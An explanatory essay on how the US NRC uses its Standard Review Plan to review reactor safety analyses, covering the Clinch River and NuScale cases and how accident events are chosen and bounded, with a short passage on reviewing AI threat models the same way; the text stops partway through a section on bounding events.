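# The NRC's Standard Review Plan: acceptance criteria for reactor safety analyses, and whether AI threat models could be reviewed the same way

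## How the NRC reviews a reactor safety analysis

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, publishes the Standard Review Plan (SRP, NUREG-0800) to guide its staff in reviewing the safety of a proposed nuclear power plant. The company that wants to build the plant, not the NRC, writes the safety analysis report. In it, the company describes the plant, works through the ways the plant could fail, and argues that the public would still be safe.

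The NRC has to decide whether a safety analysis is good enough, although the people who wrote it know the plant better than anyone else and want it approved. The agency relies a fair amount on the judgment of good engineers who read the report closely. Since 1975 it has also set out in the SRP, topic by topic, what its reviewers should examine and what they may accept. The SRP covers light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as their coolant and supply all of the commercial nuclear power in the United States.

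### What the reviewers are protecting

Splitting uranium produces radioactive fragments, almost all of which stay inside the small ceramic fuel pellets where they form. The pellets are sealed in long metal tubes called cladding. The tubes stand in water inside a thick steel vessel, which together with its piping makes up the reactor coolant system. The containment, a steel or concrete structure, surrounds this system and is strong enough to hold the steam that a broken pipe would release. To reach the public, radioactive material has to get past each of these barriers in turn or escape through a pipe or valve that bypasses one.

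The barriers are not fully independent. Fission fragments keep producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down. If the cooling fails, the water boils away, the cladding overheats and bursts, and the fuel can melt. Heat, steam and hydrogen from the hot metal then strain the containment. A large pipe break therefore damages one barrier directly and threatens the others by letting cooling water escape, which is why much of a safety review concerns pumps, valves and power supplies.

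The SRP's chapters match these barriers fairly directly. The NRC's *NUREG-0800 March 2007 Final* (2007), the full edition of that year, has a 36-page section on the fuel system. Chapter 5 covers the coolant boundary, from the toughness of the vessel steel to leak detection, and Chapter 6 covers the containment, including how operators test it for leaks.

### One application, from docketing to permit

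The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned electricity company, wants to build a small reactor at Clinch River, near Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The design is the BWRX-300, a 300-megawatt boiling-water reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi. TVA chose the older of the NRC's licensing routes, which has two steps. The applicant first submits a preliminary safety analysis report for a construction permit, and later submits a final report for an operating licence.

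Pre-application work had begun in February 2022, according to the NRC's project page, *Clinch River Nuclear Site Application*, and the staff assessed a draft before TVA filed anything. During refuelling, workers remove a gate, and the water in the spent fuel pool joins the water above the reactor. In December 2024 TVA met with the staff solely to discuss whether the SRP sections on fuel storage and fuel handling then apply to the whole body of water. The meeting shows that applicants use the SRP too, reading the reviewers' criteria before they write the analysis.

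TVA filed its environmental report on 28 April 2025 and its preliminary safety analysis report on 20 May. The NRC staff first checked only whether the application was complete enough to review. They accepted it on 9 July, and the NRC entered it on its docket, which formally started the review. The agency expected to finish by December 2026, barring difficult technical issues or design changes, according to the American Nuclear Society's news article *NRC dockets TVA's Clinch River construction application* (2025).

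Reviewers then went through the report section by section. For Section 9.1.2, on fuel storage, NRC staff compared TVA's text with Chapter 9 of the SRP and with interim guidance from October 2022 on construction permits. When reviewers cannot reach a conclusion from what the applicant has written, the staff send a formal written question, called a request for additional information. One such request to TVA concerned quality assurance and followed a letter from TVA of September 2024. Its first item cites the regulation that requires a description of the quality assurance programme and then quotes TVA's statement, so the applicant can see which rule the question is based on.

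TVA's answer to the NRC's request number 001 on the permit application itself, *Submittal of Tennessee Valley Authority Response to NRC Request for Additional Information* (2026), became public on 31 March 2026, almost nine months after the NRC docketed the application. In the meantime, NRC staff audited the application, which means they looked directly at the applicant's supporting calculations and files. They had completed an advanced version of their own evaluation by the end of December 2025, and they summarised the audit in a memorandum of 4 May 2026.

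The review ran faster than planned. In *Clinch River Nuclear Site, Unit 1, Construction Permit Application Review Status*, a letter to TVA, lead project manager Vivanco (2026) moved the final safety evaluation from November to June 2026 and cut the estimated staff time for the whole review from 25,000 hours to 16,500. At that estimate, reviewing a preliminary design of a type the agency already knows well takes about eight people working for a year, plus $1.4 million for contractors.

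The applicant writes the safety analysis, and the NRC staff write a safety evaluation report on it. ANS's *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation* (2026) lists the five findings in the Clinch River report. The staff found that the application met the Atomic Energy Act and the Commission's regulations, and that it conformed to the applicable guidance "with acceptable variances". They found reasonable assurance that the final design would conform to its design basis with an adequate safety margin, and that TVA could build the plant in line with the permit and the rules. They also found that TVA had the money and the competence to do it. The standard throughout is "reasonable assurance", which doesn't require the staff to find that an accident is impossible.

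### The second set of readers

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an independent committee of experts, also reviews the analysis. The Atomic Energy Act requires it to review every application for a construction permit and to publish a report. The ACRS advises the Commission, which makes the decision. For Clinch River, the ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2026) supported the permit, and its reasoning illustrates how much such a permit leaves undecided.

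The isolation condenser system has three separate trains that remove heat from the reactor when valves seal it off from the rest of the plant. The system also protects the vessel against overpressure, which safety valves do in other designs. The committee thought the loss of all three trains highly unlikely, partly because a physical interlock stops anyone from closing off more than one. TVA had not described this interlock in its preliminary report, but it explained the interlock to the committee at a meeting in April 2026 and promised to describe it in the final report. The committee also recalled Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, where an unexamined interaction contributed to the loss of a similar function. TVA said its operating licence application would show how the plant copes if the whole system fails.

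A larger unresolved issue was the Safety Strategy, GE Vernova Hitachi's own method for organising its analysis, which groups the plant's protections into five "defense lines". The staff had not finished reviewing the method when the committee reported. They had decided that they did not need to finish for a construction permit, even though they had noticed that the method handles the more frequent disturbances differently from the way earlier applicants met the regulations. TVA and the staff will have to settle that before the plant runs. Waiting is defensible because TVA cannot load fuel without the operating licence, but it means that a favourable finding at the permit stage depends partly on promises to resolve issues later.

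Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026), which draws on the agency's announcement, reported that the NRC held a public hearing in Oak Ridge in August and approved the permit on 29 September 2026. The agency said that the review took 14 months and that the shorter schedule did not make it less thorough, though here the NRC is judging its own work. The ACRS, which has less reason to praise the schedule, also called the review efficient, and attributed this to a sufficiently complete design and preliminary report.

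Parts of this procedure are changing. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations and guidance and to license reactors faster. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the rules for hearings, effective 15 May. In November the agency announced a rule that would focus ACRS reviews on novel and safety-significant issues. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the rule takes effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments, so late January 2027 is the earliest it could apply. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) describes each measure in a much broader proposal from July, which would, among other things, let applicants propose alternatives to fixed criteria in the regulations.

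### Where the Standard Review Plan came from

The NRC first issued the SRP in 1975, the year the agency opened, and drew on the experience of its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission. An internal letter that August made the plan a routine tool for the staff. The letter described it as "the integrated result of the hundreds of conscious choices" that the staff and the nuclear industry had made in developing design criteria. The plan collected what the staff had come to accept over years of deciding cases in discussion with the industry, and was not derived from a theory of reactor safety.

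The 1981 edition, the first to be numbered NUREG-0800, included new positions that came out of the Three Mile Island accident. For each topic, it identified all the applicable NRC requirements and described how a reviewer would determine that an applicant had met them. The staff began another update in 1991 to account for new designs, but got only as far as a draft in 1996. They could use the draft's changed criteria only where the changes were based on rules or guidance that the agency had approved separately. In 2005 the Commission, expecting many new applications, ordered a full revision, and the staff finished all sections by March 2007.

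The NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* (2014) added a second part to its introduction for small modular reactors that use light water. It lets the staff write a review standard for a particular design, in consultation with the applicant, and spend most of their effort on the equipment that matters most to safety and risk. This part applies only to the newer licensing route, in which a company can apply for a single combined licence, so it did not govern Clinch River, even though that reactor is small.

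The plan's stated purpose is still "to assure the quality and uniformity of staff safety reviews". Its secondary purpose is to inform the public and the industry. Uniformity matters because two companies with the same pump should get the same answer about it. It is hard to achieve because several offices share the review of one plant and the reviewers change over the years. The NRC's *Standard Review Plans and Associated Review Standards* page lists similar plans that the agency has written for other kinds of licence, such as those for dry storage casks and uranium extraction.

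The NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* (SRP) has 19 chapters, numbered to match the safety analysis report, so a reviewer reading Section 9.1.2 of the applicant's report uses Section 9.1.2 of the SRP. The NRC's web page for the plan lists chapters on the site and structures first, followed by the reactor, coolant system, safety systems, controls and electric power. Chapter 15 covers transient and accident analysis, and the last chapters cover human factors and severe accidents.

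### Inside one section

Each section has the same parts in the same order. The first part, review responsibilities, lists the group that leads the review and any groups that help. In the original plan, the NRC's *Standard Review Plan, Section 15.0, Introduction*, from November 1975, divided the accident chapter among four branches. The Reactor Systems Branch reviewed nearly all the accidents, the Core Performance Branch reviewed the physics data and fuel damage, and two others handled radiation doses and spills outside the containment. The Reactor Systems Branch could also ask for an independent check, in which colleagues ran the agency's own computer codes with the applicant's input data.

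The areas of review come next and cover the systems, analyses and data that the reviewer has to look at, along with whatever the reviewer needs from other groups. The acceptance criteria follow and are the central part of the section. The staff list the regulations that apply and set out an approach they have already judged sufficient to meet those regulations. An applicant may propose a different approach but has to justify it. Some criteria concern the design itself, such as the choice of materials, and others concern performance, such as whether a system is reliable and available when the plant needs it.

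The review procedures guide the reviewer step by step. The NRC's draft *NUREG-0800, Standard Review Plan, Introduction* (2011) illustrates this with an imaginary "Q" system that has to deliver set flows of fluid under varying conditions. The main reviewer examines the piping, pumps and design parameters to judge whether the flows are right for the job and whether the system can deliver them. Under other sections, one reviewer identifies a startup test that would demonstrate the flows, and others look at the operating limits, the reliability programme and maintenance. Several reviewers therefore check the same equipment independently, but their work overlaps a good deal. The NRC staff offered the example partly to argue for a leaner process for small reactors.

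The section's evaluation findings give the type of conclusion the reviewer should be able to reach. The staff include this conclusion in the published safety evaluation report, where they must also record what the applicant changed during the review, what remains open, and every departure from the acceptance criteria, with their reasons for allowing it. The implementation part covers how the NRC will use the section and which edition an applicant must address, normally the one in force six months before docketing. The section ends with a list of references.

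The review still requires judgment. The NRC describes the staff's work as an independent audit of the applicant's analysis, and the reviewer and the branch chief decide beforehand how deep to go. They may review a design lightly if it matches one they approved recently, or closely examine an unusual feature for which the SRP has no criteria. A reviewer who departs from the plan in this way needs management approval and must document the review's scope and depth in the safety evaluation report, where later readers can see how the staff used their judgment.

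### The same problem in AI

An AI threat model is a developer's account of how an AI system could cause serious harm. It describes who or what acts, the steps and capabilities involved, and the effect. A developer might describe how someone with no training in biology could use a model to get through the stages of making a dangerous pathogen, and which stages the model would make easier. Anyone reviewing such an account is in much the same position as the NRC, because the developer wrote it, knows the system best and has a commercial interest in the answer, and nobody wants to learn about the harm by experience. Some people who think about AI oversight look to nuclear review as an example because the NRC has worked under those conditions for half a century, with criteria that applicants can read before they file and reasons that outsiders can read afterwards.

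## What an acceptance criterion is and how far it binds

An acceptance criterion is a condition that the NRC staff will accept as satisfying a particular regulation if the applicant meets it. The staff write the criteria down in advance, and applicants can read them before filing, but the criteria are not law. Without the link to a regulation, a criterion would only be an engineer's preference.

The NRC also uses the phrase "acceptance criteria" for two other things. Section 50.46 of its regulations, "Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems", sets limits such as a maximum cladding temperature, which are binding because the Commission put them in the regulation itself. Another section, "Contents of applications; technical information", requires a company that wants a standard design certified to propose "inspections, tests, analyses, and acceptance criteria" for checking that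 a finished plant matches the approved design. The criteria in the SRP concern the safety analysis, and applicants have more freedom to depart from them.

### One requirement, from statute to finding

In a published transcript of a Commission meeting, Commissioner Peter Bradford described a chain of reasoning from staff experience to the SRP, then to the regulations, and finally to adequate protection of the public. The chain is easier to follow with a single requirement, such as keeping the fuel intact during an ordinary disturbance.

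Under the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC must have reasonable assurance that a plant will adequately protect public health and safety. An engineer can't work out from that general standard how hot a fuel rod may get.

General Design Criterion (GDC) 10 is one of the broad design requirements in Appendix A to Part 50 of the NRC's rules. It requires the core and its cooling, control and protection systems to have enough margin to keep the fuel within "specified acceptable fuel design limits". This applies to normal operation and to anticipated operational occurrences, which are disturbances expected at least once in a plant's life, such as losing power from the grid. GDC 10 is binding but sets no numerical limits.

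The draft revision of SRP Section 15.0, the NRC's *Introduction* (2023) to the accident chapter, lists meeting the fuel design limits as the acceptance criterion for fuel performance in every anticipated occurrence. Typical examples include limits that prevent the cladding from overheating and the centre of a pellet from melting. To check for overheating in a pressurized-water reactor, engineers divide the heat flow at which a film of steam would start to insulate the cladding by the heat flow they calculate. The ratio must not fall below a limit somewhat above 1, which depends on the fuel and the method of calculation.

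A review procedure is an instruction to the staff on how to check the result, so an applicant can't pass or fail it. For example, in a turbine trip, the turbine suddenly stops taking steam. The assumptions that produce the highest pressure in the coolant system may not be the ones that leave the fuel with the least margin, so the reviewer has to check that the applicant also ran the version that is worst for the fuel.

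If the staff accept the analysis, they state in the safety evaluation report that the fuel stays within its limits during a turbine trip and that the design therefore meets GDC 10 in that respect. This finding applies to one plant, and it can be wrong even when the criterion is sound, for instance if the reviewer misses an error in the calculation.

Congress would have to amend the statute, and the Commission must go through formal rulemaking to change a regulation. The director of the responsible NRC office can approve a change to the SRP, according to the NRC's 2014 introduction to the plan, so the staff can update a criterion much more easily than the regulation behind it. This is useful when knowledge improves, but it is also a good reason not to give the criteria the force of law.

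### The duty to list every difference

Since 1982 the NRC has allowed this freedom but required applicants to explain any departures. The rule, now 10 CFR 50.34(h), applies to construction permits and operating licences for light-water reactors. The applicant must evaluate its plant against the SRP, identify "all differences" from the acceptance criteria, and discuss how each alternative complies with the underlying regulation. The same paragraph states that the SRP is not a substitute for the regulations and that "compliance is not a requirement".

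The duty covers design features, analytical techniques and procedural measures, so a company with conventional pumps and pipes would still have to declare an unusual method of calculating fuel temperatures. Part 52 of the regulations, which governs the newer licensing route, has nearly identical paragraphs for design certifications, combined licences, early site permits, standard design approvals and manufacturing licences.

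The NRC's *Guidance for Implementing Standard Review Plan Rule* (1982), an October letter to the whole industry from licensing director Darrell Eisenhut, introduced draft guidance on what such a list should look like and asked for comments. The draft suggested a table that briefly described each difference and cited the part of the safety analysis report that discussed it. It also gave examples of explanations the staff would consider thorough enough. Applicants would not have to discuss the NRC's regulatory guides separately, because the SRP already cited the relevant ones.

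The rule makes the applicant do most of the work of pointing out an unusual design, working out which regulation it affects, and explaining the concern. Without the rule, an applicant could describe the design in the middle of a long report and leave the reviewer to find it. An applicant that follows a criterion benefits from a judgment the staff have already made, but one that departs from it must make its own case and supply enough information for the staff to check the result independently. The reviewer still can't reject an alternative just for being different, because the legal test is whether it meets the regulation.

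This arrangement probably makes applicants somewhat reluctant to change methods. A company with a better method may stay with the familiar one to avoid spending months defending the change. That is a drawback, although it also means that departures tend to come from companies that have thought about them.

The SRP also matters before the review begins. The staff decide within 60 days whether to docket an application under Part 52. According to the NRC's *Acceptance Review Process* (2014), they use the SRP to help judge whether the application contains enough technical information. That edition raised the standard from enough information to "begin" the review to enough to "conduct" it. It also states that conforming to guidance is not required but makes the review easier. An applicant that ignored the SRP without explanation would not break a safety rule by its choice of design, but its application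 would lack something it must contain, and the NRC might not start the review.

Even an honest list could leave out a design feature that no criterion covers, because an applicant can only declare differences from something the staff have written down. The NRC handles this partly by telling reviewers to look harder at unique features that the SRP does not address.

### When a difference needs an exemption

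Some SRP criteria repeat a regulation, as Eisenhut's letter pointed out. An applicant that departs from one of these also departs from the regulation, so an explanation in a table isn't enough. The applicant normally needs an exemption, which the NRC grants under separate legal criteria after finding, among other things, that it poses no undue risk to public health and safety.

So an applicant has to know which kind of requirement applies. The regulation itself sets the cladding temperature limit for a loss-of-coolant accident, so an applicant can't substitute its own number by explaining the difference. GDC 10 doesn't set the fuel design limits, so an applicant can propose limits suited to its fuel without an exemption if it can justify them.

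Power Magazine reported that the NRC's July 2026 proposal would let applicants justify departures from the General Design Criteria in the application, without a separate exemption request. The proposal was still not final in late October, when the NRC completed a narrower rule on the use of data from government reactor projects. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described the narrower rule as the first major change to reactor regulations under the 2025 executive order.

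### Which edition applies

For Clinch River, the applicable edition of the SRP was the one in effect on 9 January 2025, six months before docketing and more than four months before TVA filed its preliminary safety analysis report. The cut-off means applicants don't have to rewrite their comparison whenever the staff revise a section. But they write the comparison before they know the docketing date, so they have to do some guesswork about which edition will apply.

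The six-month rule fixes the edition that an applicant has to compare its design with, but the NRC's 2014 introduction provides for the staff to use the version in effect at the time of the review. The staff are also supposed to take account of newer regulations, guidance and published positions. A company can therefore compare its design with the right edition and still get questions based on a later one. There is a reasonable case for this, since reviewers shouldn't ignore what they have learned about safety, but it means the rule protects applicants less than it seems to.

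### Criteria for designs and criteria for performance

Reviewers need different evidence for the SRP's design-based and performance-based criteria. A design-based criterion might require a pipe to be made of steel that can withstand the temperature and radiation around it. The reviewer can check this from drawings and specifications before anyone builds the pipe.

The NRC's example of a performance-based criterion is a requirement that a system deliver at least 40 gallons (about 150 litres) of fluid per minute. The reviewer may decide, without independently calculating the flow, that the application contains enough information for the licensing decision. Workers then measure the flow before the plant starts operating. This kind of criterion gives applicants more freedom, because they can use any pump that delivers the required flow, but part of the evidence is available only after construction.

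Reviewers can take the simpler route when the equipment matters less. Under the approach for small light-water reactors, the staff ask whether an item is "safety-related", meaning the plant formally relies on it to cope with design basis events, and whether it contributes significantly to the risk of a severe accident. If both are true, the review is much like a traditional one, with detailed analysis and often an independent calculation. The system in the flow example is safety-related but contributes little to that risk, so the reviewer may rely more on quality assurance requirements and tests. Items that are neither safety-related nor significant to risk get the lightest review.

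The NRC applies this grading only to physical structures, systems and components. It excludes training, operating procedures and human factors because the staff had no accepted way to assign risk numbers to them. Reviewers use their traditional methods for these topics.

### How much reviewers can still decide

Reviewers can vary the depth of a review or skip parts of it with their managers' approval. They can also accept an alternative to a criterion, though the test for doing so differs slightly between documents. Under 50.34(h), the alternative must be an acceptable way to comply with the regulation. The 2023 draft of Section 15.0 has a more demanding test for accident analysis, in which the reviewer decides whether alternative criteria are "equivalent or more conservative" than the current ones.

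The difference matters when the existing criterion is stricter than the regulation requires. An applicant might show that a looser limit satisfies the regulation but fail to show that it is as conservative as the old limit. The regulation should prevail, since the SRP is only guidance. A reviewer working from the draft section might still ask for more than the regulation requires, and the applicant might find it easier to comply than to argue.

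Some criteria also leave a lot to judgment even when nobody departs from them. The NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods*, which the staff wrote for a small reactor called mPower, requires a computer model to predict the important physical effects "reasonably well". The acceptable imprecision depends on how much uncertainty the safety calculation can tolerate. Competent reviewers can apply such a criterion, but they might disagree about whether a model meets it.

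The NRC has tried to limit such disagreements. Branch technical positions, which are appendices to the SRP, record solutions the staff accepted in earlier cases so that reviewers can treat similar cases alike. When several companies want to build the same certified design, the staff decide the common questions in one reference application and apply those decisions to the later ones. This is a fairly reliable way to get uniform answers, but it only helps when the plants are the same.

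It is harder to know how uniform the reviews are in practice. The NRC acknowledges in its 2014 introduction that the use of the simpler review methods will vary with the reviewer's professional judgment, "as do the traditional review approaches", but doesn't estimate by how much. A good test would be to give the same section of an application to two separate teams and compare their findings, or to compare the requests for additional information that different reviewers made about similar designs. The evidence considered so far includes no such test, and no audit of consistency by the NRC's Inspector General or the Government Accountability Office. It supports the conclusion that the SRP gives reviewers a common starting point and makes their departures from it visible, but not that two teams would reach the same answer.

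### Criteria written for one reactor

The mPower design differed from the large reactors the SRP was written for. It was an integral pressurized-water reactor, which has major parts of the coolant system inside the reactor vessel. If the company had used the ordinary SRP, it would have had to explain many differences that had little to do with safety, and some of the design's unusual features would have had no acceptance criterion.

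The NRC responded with a design-specific review standard. The staff went through the SRP section by section and decided which parts to use unchanged, edit, replace, or leave out because they didn't apply. They issued the mPower section on accident analysis methods in May 2013, for interim use and comment. It has the same structure and legal status as an SRP section, so applicants may depart from it if they explain how their alternative meets the regulations.

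The Part 52 rule on design certifications requires a comparison with the SRP and doesn't mention design-specific standards. The staff wrote in the mPower document that a comparison with the design-specific standard would be "sufficient to meet the intent" of the rule. In their 2014 introduction, they extended this to a public draft of the standard if the final version isn't ready. This reading is sensible, because a comparison with irrelevant criteria would be of little use, but it goes beyond the words of the regulation.

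A more serious worry is that the applicant helps to shape the standard. The staff write it while the company is still developing the design, and they depend on the company for design details and early risk estimates. They aim to publish a draft a year before the application arrives and the final version by the time they docket the application. A company could try to push for criteria that favor what its design already does well, and reviewers who have spent years discussing a design may find it hard to judge it impartially.

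The arrangement has some safeguards against this. The applicant can't negotiate away the regulations, and the public can read and comment on the draft. The staff also check how the applicant classifies equipment by safety and risk, and they can adjust the standard if the final application differs from what they expected. These safeguards seem adequate for a variation on a familiar type of reactor. They would be weaker if the regulations were vague, because the review would then depend mostly on the tailored criteria.

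### NuScale and a reactor that might restart

NuScale Power's application for a small modular reactor raised this problem with a regulation. Each module in the design produces 50 megawatts of electricity, and its emergency cooling works without safety-related electrical power or water from outside. This eliminates a lot of equipment that could fail, but also the injected water that helps keep existing pressurized-water reactors shut down. That water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons.

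NuScale relied on control rods to stop the chain reaction. After a shutdown, the water cools and becomes denser, which at some stages in the fuel's life makes a chain reaction easier to sustain. If one rod stuck outside the core and the ordinary boron systems were unavailable, the reactor could start producing power again. NuScale calculated that the fuel would stay within its design limits if this happened.

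The question was whether GDC 27 allowed it. The regulation requires the systems that control the chain reaction to be capable of "reliably controlling reactivity changes" after an accident, with margin for stuck rods, so that the core can still be cooled. In a September 2016 letter, before NuScale applied, NRC staff told the company that this meant keeping the reactor shut down beyond the first phase of the accident, using only safety-related equipment. NuScale disagreed and replied with a white paper, *NuScale Reactivity Control Regulatory Compliance and Safety* (2016), arguing that it needed no exemption.

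*NuScale Power Exemption Request from 10 CFR Part 50, Appendix A* (Doane, 2018), written for the Commission by the agency's senior staff official, sets out decent arguments on both sides. An early draft of the General Design Criteria required systems capable of "making and holding the core subcritical", meaning unable to sustain a chain reaction. The Atomic Energy Commission dropped those words before it issued the final criteria in 1971. NuScale took this as evidence that GDC 27 was about cooling the core, and that a reactor could return to low power if its cooling system could handle the heat.

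The staff explained the change differently. Westinghouse had pointed out that licensed plants already returned to power briefly after a main steam line break, before boron shut them down again. The draft wording would have ruled those plants out. By the staff's account, the Atomic Energy Commission meant to tolerate a restart of a few minutes and never considered a lasting one. Other regulations also seemed to be written for a reactor that stays shut down. GDC 34, for example, requires a system to remove the heat left over after shutdown but doesn't mention heat from a continuing chain reaction.

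NuScale's reading fits the words of GDC 27 better, and Doane acknowledged that the missing language raised the question, but the staff's reading is more consistent with the rest of the regulations. The staff argued in part that no other rule dealt with a long-lasting restart. That is a good reason to want such a rule, but it is weaker support for the view that GDC 27 already covered the problem.

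NuScale included an exemption request in its application, although it maintained that it didn't need one. The staff set three conditions for accepting the exemption. A return to power must not take the fuel beyond its design limits. Such an event must not be expected during the lifetime of a module. And the added risk at a plant with several modules must not seriously reduce the margin between the design's estimated accident frequencies and the Commission's safety goals.

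Reactor designers normally have to meet the fuel design limits during anticipated occurrences, while the NRC tolerates some cladding damage in rarer accidents. Under the first condition, the staff applied those limits to an accident in exchange for dropping the requirement that the reactor stay shut down. On the second condition, NuScale estimated the chance of a return to power at less than one in a million per module per year, and the staff still had to check that estimate. The ACRS found the conditions reasonable in February 2018, provided that the staff assessed the overall risk for the whole facility instead of for a single module.

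If NuScale had won the argument about wording, it would still have had to show that it could cool the core, but it would not have had to justify an exception to the rules for a reactor that might restart. The exemption request required that justification and brought the issue to the Commission, which had the final say. The NRC certified the design in January 2023 (NRC, *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification*, 2023).

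The case also shows that written criteria may not cover a new design. NuScale knew before it applied that the staff wanted an exemption, but Doane did not set out the conditions for granting it until her October 2018 paper, when the application was already under review. The staff could hardly have written those conditions in 1975 for a reactor that nobody had designed. They have since put their reading of the rule into the 2023 draft of SRP Section 15.0, where they instruct reviewers to make sure that a reactor stays subcritical beyond the short term and cite Doane's paper as an example. The next company with a similar design will be able to see the problem before it applies.

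## Which accidents and hazards must be analysed

NuScale and the NRC staff disagreed about an event that both knew could happen. An event the applicant never considered is harder to review, because there is no result to compare with a criterion. Under the SRP's accident chapter, the reviewer examines the choice of events before examining how the plant responds to them.

Section 15.0 contains the guidance on choosing events. The NRC's index for the chapter lists Revision 3, from March 2007, as the latest issued version and Revision 4, from July 2023, as a draft. The agency last updated the index in October 2023, and it still listed them this way in July 2026. The staff present the draft mostly as a tidier version of the same guidance, but it is stricter about how applicants identify events.

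### The search for initiating events

An initiating event is the failure or disturbance that starts an accident sequence, such as a pump stopping or a pipe breaking. In both versions, the reviewer must make sure the applicant's events represent "a sufficiently broad spectrum". In the 2023 draft, the NRC staff added that the applicant must have made a "systematic and comprehensive search", based on the features of its own plant and site. This gives the reviewer something more definite to check, because they can find out which systems the engineers went through and why they dropped some events, whereas confirming that a spectrum is broad enough requires knowing what is missing from it.

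Section 15.0 doesn't prescribe a method for the search. Engineers commonly go through the plant system by system and work out what would happen if each pump stopped or each valve opened at the wrong time. They can also start from a bad outcome, such as overheated fuel, and work backwards to the failures that could cause it. An applicant that did both could compare the results and recheck whichever search missed an event that the other found.

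The draft also gives 23 anticipated operational occurrences (AOOs) and eight postulated accidents as examples from earlier reviews of operating reactors. These are a starting point, and the staff warn that a new design may need different events. The examples have been incomplete even for familiar reactors. The NRC's 2007 version has only six postulated accidents and leaves out the rupture of a steam generator tube, which lets radioactive coolant leak into the steam system. The SRP had contained a separate section on the radiation doses from that accident since 1975, but an engineer who used the 2007 examples as a checklist would have missed the accident.

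### Sorting events by how often they happen

After finding the events, the applicant sorts them by expected frequency. Designers expect AOOs to occur during the plant's life. They don't expect a postulated accident, but they design the plant to withstand one. The category determines how much damage the reviewer may accept, so an applicant that reclassified an AOO as a postulated accident would face looser limits. To guard against this, the reviewer checks that the application describes what could cause each event and states its category.

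Two events that sound alike can belong in different categories. When a reactor coolant pump loses power, it keeps spinning for a while and the flow falls gradually. The examples treat this as an AOO. If the pump's rotor seizes, the flow through that pump drops almost at once, and the event is a postulated accident. The category of a dropped control rod depends on the type of reactor. In a pressurized-water reactor, the rods hang above the core, so a dropped rod falls in and absorbs neutrons, which is an AOO. In a boiling-water reactor, the rods enter from below, so a dropped rod falls out of the core and sharply raises the power around it, which is a postulated accident.

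Section 15.0 sets no numerical boundary between the categories. Older plants may keep a finer division from their original licences, between incidents expected several times and those that may happen once. *The Regulatory Treatment of Low Frequency External Events* (Grabaskas, Chen and Denning, 2022) describes a newer licensing approach in which an event counts as an AOO if its estimated frequency is above one in a hundred per year. A numerical boundary settles some disputes about which category an event belongs in, but others become disputes about how to estimate its frequency.

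The 2023 draft has a third category, beyond-design-basis events, for sequences that designers didn't fully consider because they seemed too unlikely. Many of these involve several independent failures. For design basis events, the applicant must assume the worst single failure in the safety equipment as well as the initiating event. If one fault disables several components, the staff count it as a single failure. A second, unrelated failure usually takes the sequence beyond the design basis.

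Applicants don't have to analyse every such combination, but the draft gives three examples that the regulations require them to address. In an anticipated transient without scram, an ordinary disturbance occurs and the automatic shutdown system fails to stop the chain reaction. In a station blackout, the plant loses both the grid and its emergency generators. The third is a loss of all alternating-current power, which the NRC handles under a separate rule and outside the accident chapter. The staff explain that the NRC added these events to its requirements because of operating experience.

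### Seven types of effect on the plant

Applicants also group AOOs and postulated accidents by how these events affect the reactor. The staff have used seven types in past reviews, with examples of each below.

| Effect on the plant | Example |
|---|---|
| More heat leaves the reactor coolant | A steam pipe breaks and the escaping steam cools the reactor too quickly |
| Less heat leaves the reactor coolant | The turbine stops taking steam |
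| Coolant flows more slowly | A coolant pump seizes |
| The chain reaction or its distribution in the core changes | A control rod moves out by mistake |
| The amount of coolant increases | The emergency cooling system starts when nobody needs it |
| The amount of coolant decreases | A coolant pipe breaks |
| Radioactive material escapes from another system or component | A crane drops a spent fuel assembly |

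The list includes too much cooling because colder water can increase the reactor's power, as in the NuScale case. An engineer who looked only for ways to lose cooling would miss this hazard.

Because accidents are grouped by their effects rather than listed by cause, an existing analysis may cover a cause that nobody thought of. If an unforeseen electrical fault slows the coolant pumps, for example, the effect on the core is much the same as in a pump failure that the applicant has already analysed. This only works if the fault doesn't affect the safety equipment. If it also disabled the shutdown system, the effect would be the same at first, but the analysis would be wrong about what happened next.

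The types can also reflect a particular kind of plant. In the 2007 version, the first two concern heat removal "by the secondary system", the separate loop that carries steam to the turbine in a pressurized-water reactor. A boiling-water reactor sends steam from the core straight to the turbine and has no such loop. In 2023, the staff changed the wording to heat removal "from the primary system", which fits both kinds of reactor. The reviewer still has to make sure that the applicant has identified every type relevant to its design, including any that aren't among the seven.

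### Finding the worst version of an event

An event such as a turbine trip can unfold differently depending on the reactor's power, the water temperature and which equipment is working. For each acceptance criterion, the applicant has to find the limiting case, the version of the event that comes closest to violating that criterion. A turbine trip can have one limiting case for coolant pressure and another for the fuel.

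When the turbine trips in a pressurized-water reactor, the steam generators remove less heat, so the coolant warms and expands, and its pressure rises. A spray of cooler water and a set of relief valves normally limit the pressure. To find the highest possible pressure, an analyst assumes that the spray and valves don't work. But water boils more easily at lower pressure, so an insulating film of steam can form on the fuel rods sooner. The analyst may therefore have to assume that the spray and valves work normally when calculating the smallest margin to overheating.

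It is therefore sometimes more cautious to assume that equipment keeps working. In the 2023 draft, the NRC staff tell reviewers to check that applicants have assumed whichever operating condition gives the most limiting result for equipment that isn't safety-related. In their example, the system that controls the water supply to the steam generators is running when a control rod starts to withdraw by mistake. The applicant should assume that the system keeps running, and may not assume a failure that would end the event early.

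The reviewer checks whether the applicant's variations include the limiting cases. Sometimes the same conditions are the worst for several criteria, but the reviewer can't assume this. If an application presented a single "worst case" for a turbine trip, the reviewer wouldn't know which limit it was the worst case for.

### When one event stands in for another

Calculating every version of every event would take a lot of work, and most results would be far from any limit. Applicants avoid much of this work by claiming that one event bounds another, meaning that it is at least as severe with respect to a given criterion. If the bounding event meets the criterion, the applicant doesn't need to calculate the other separately.

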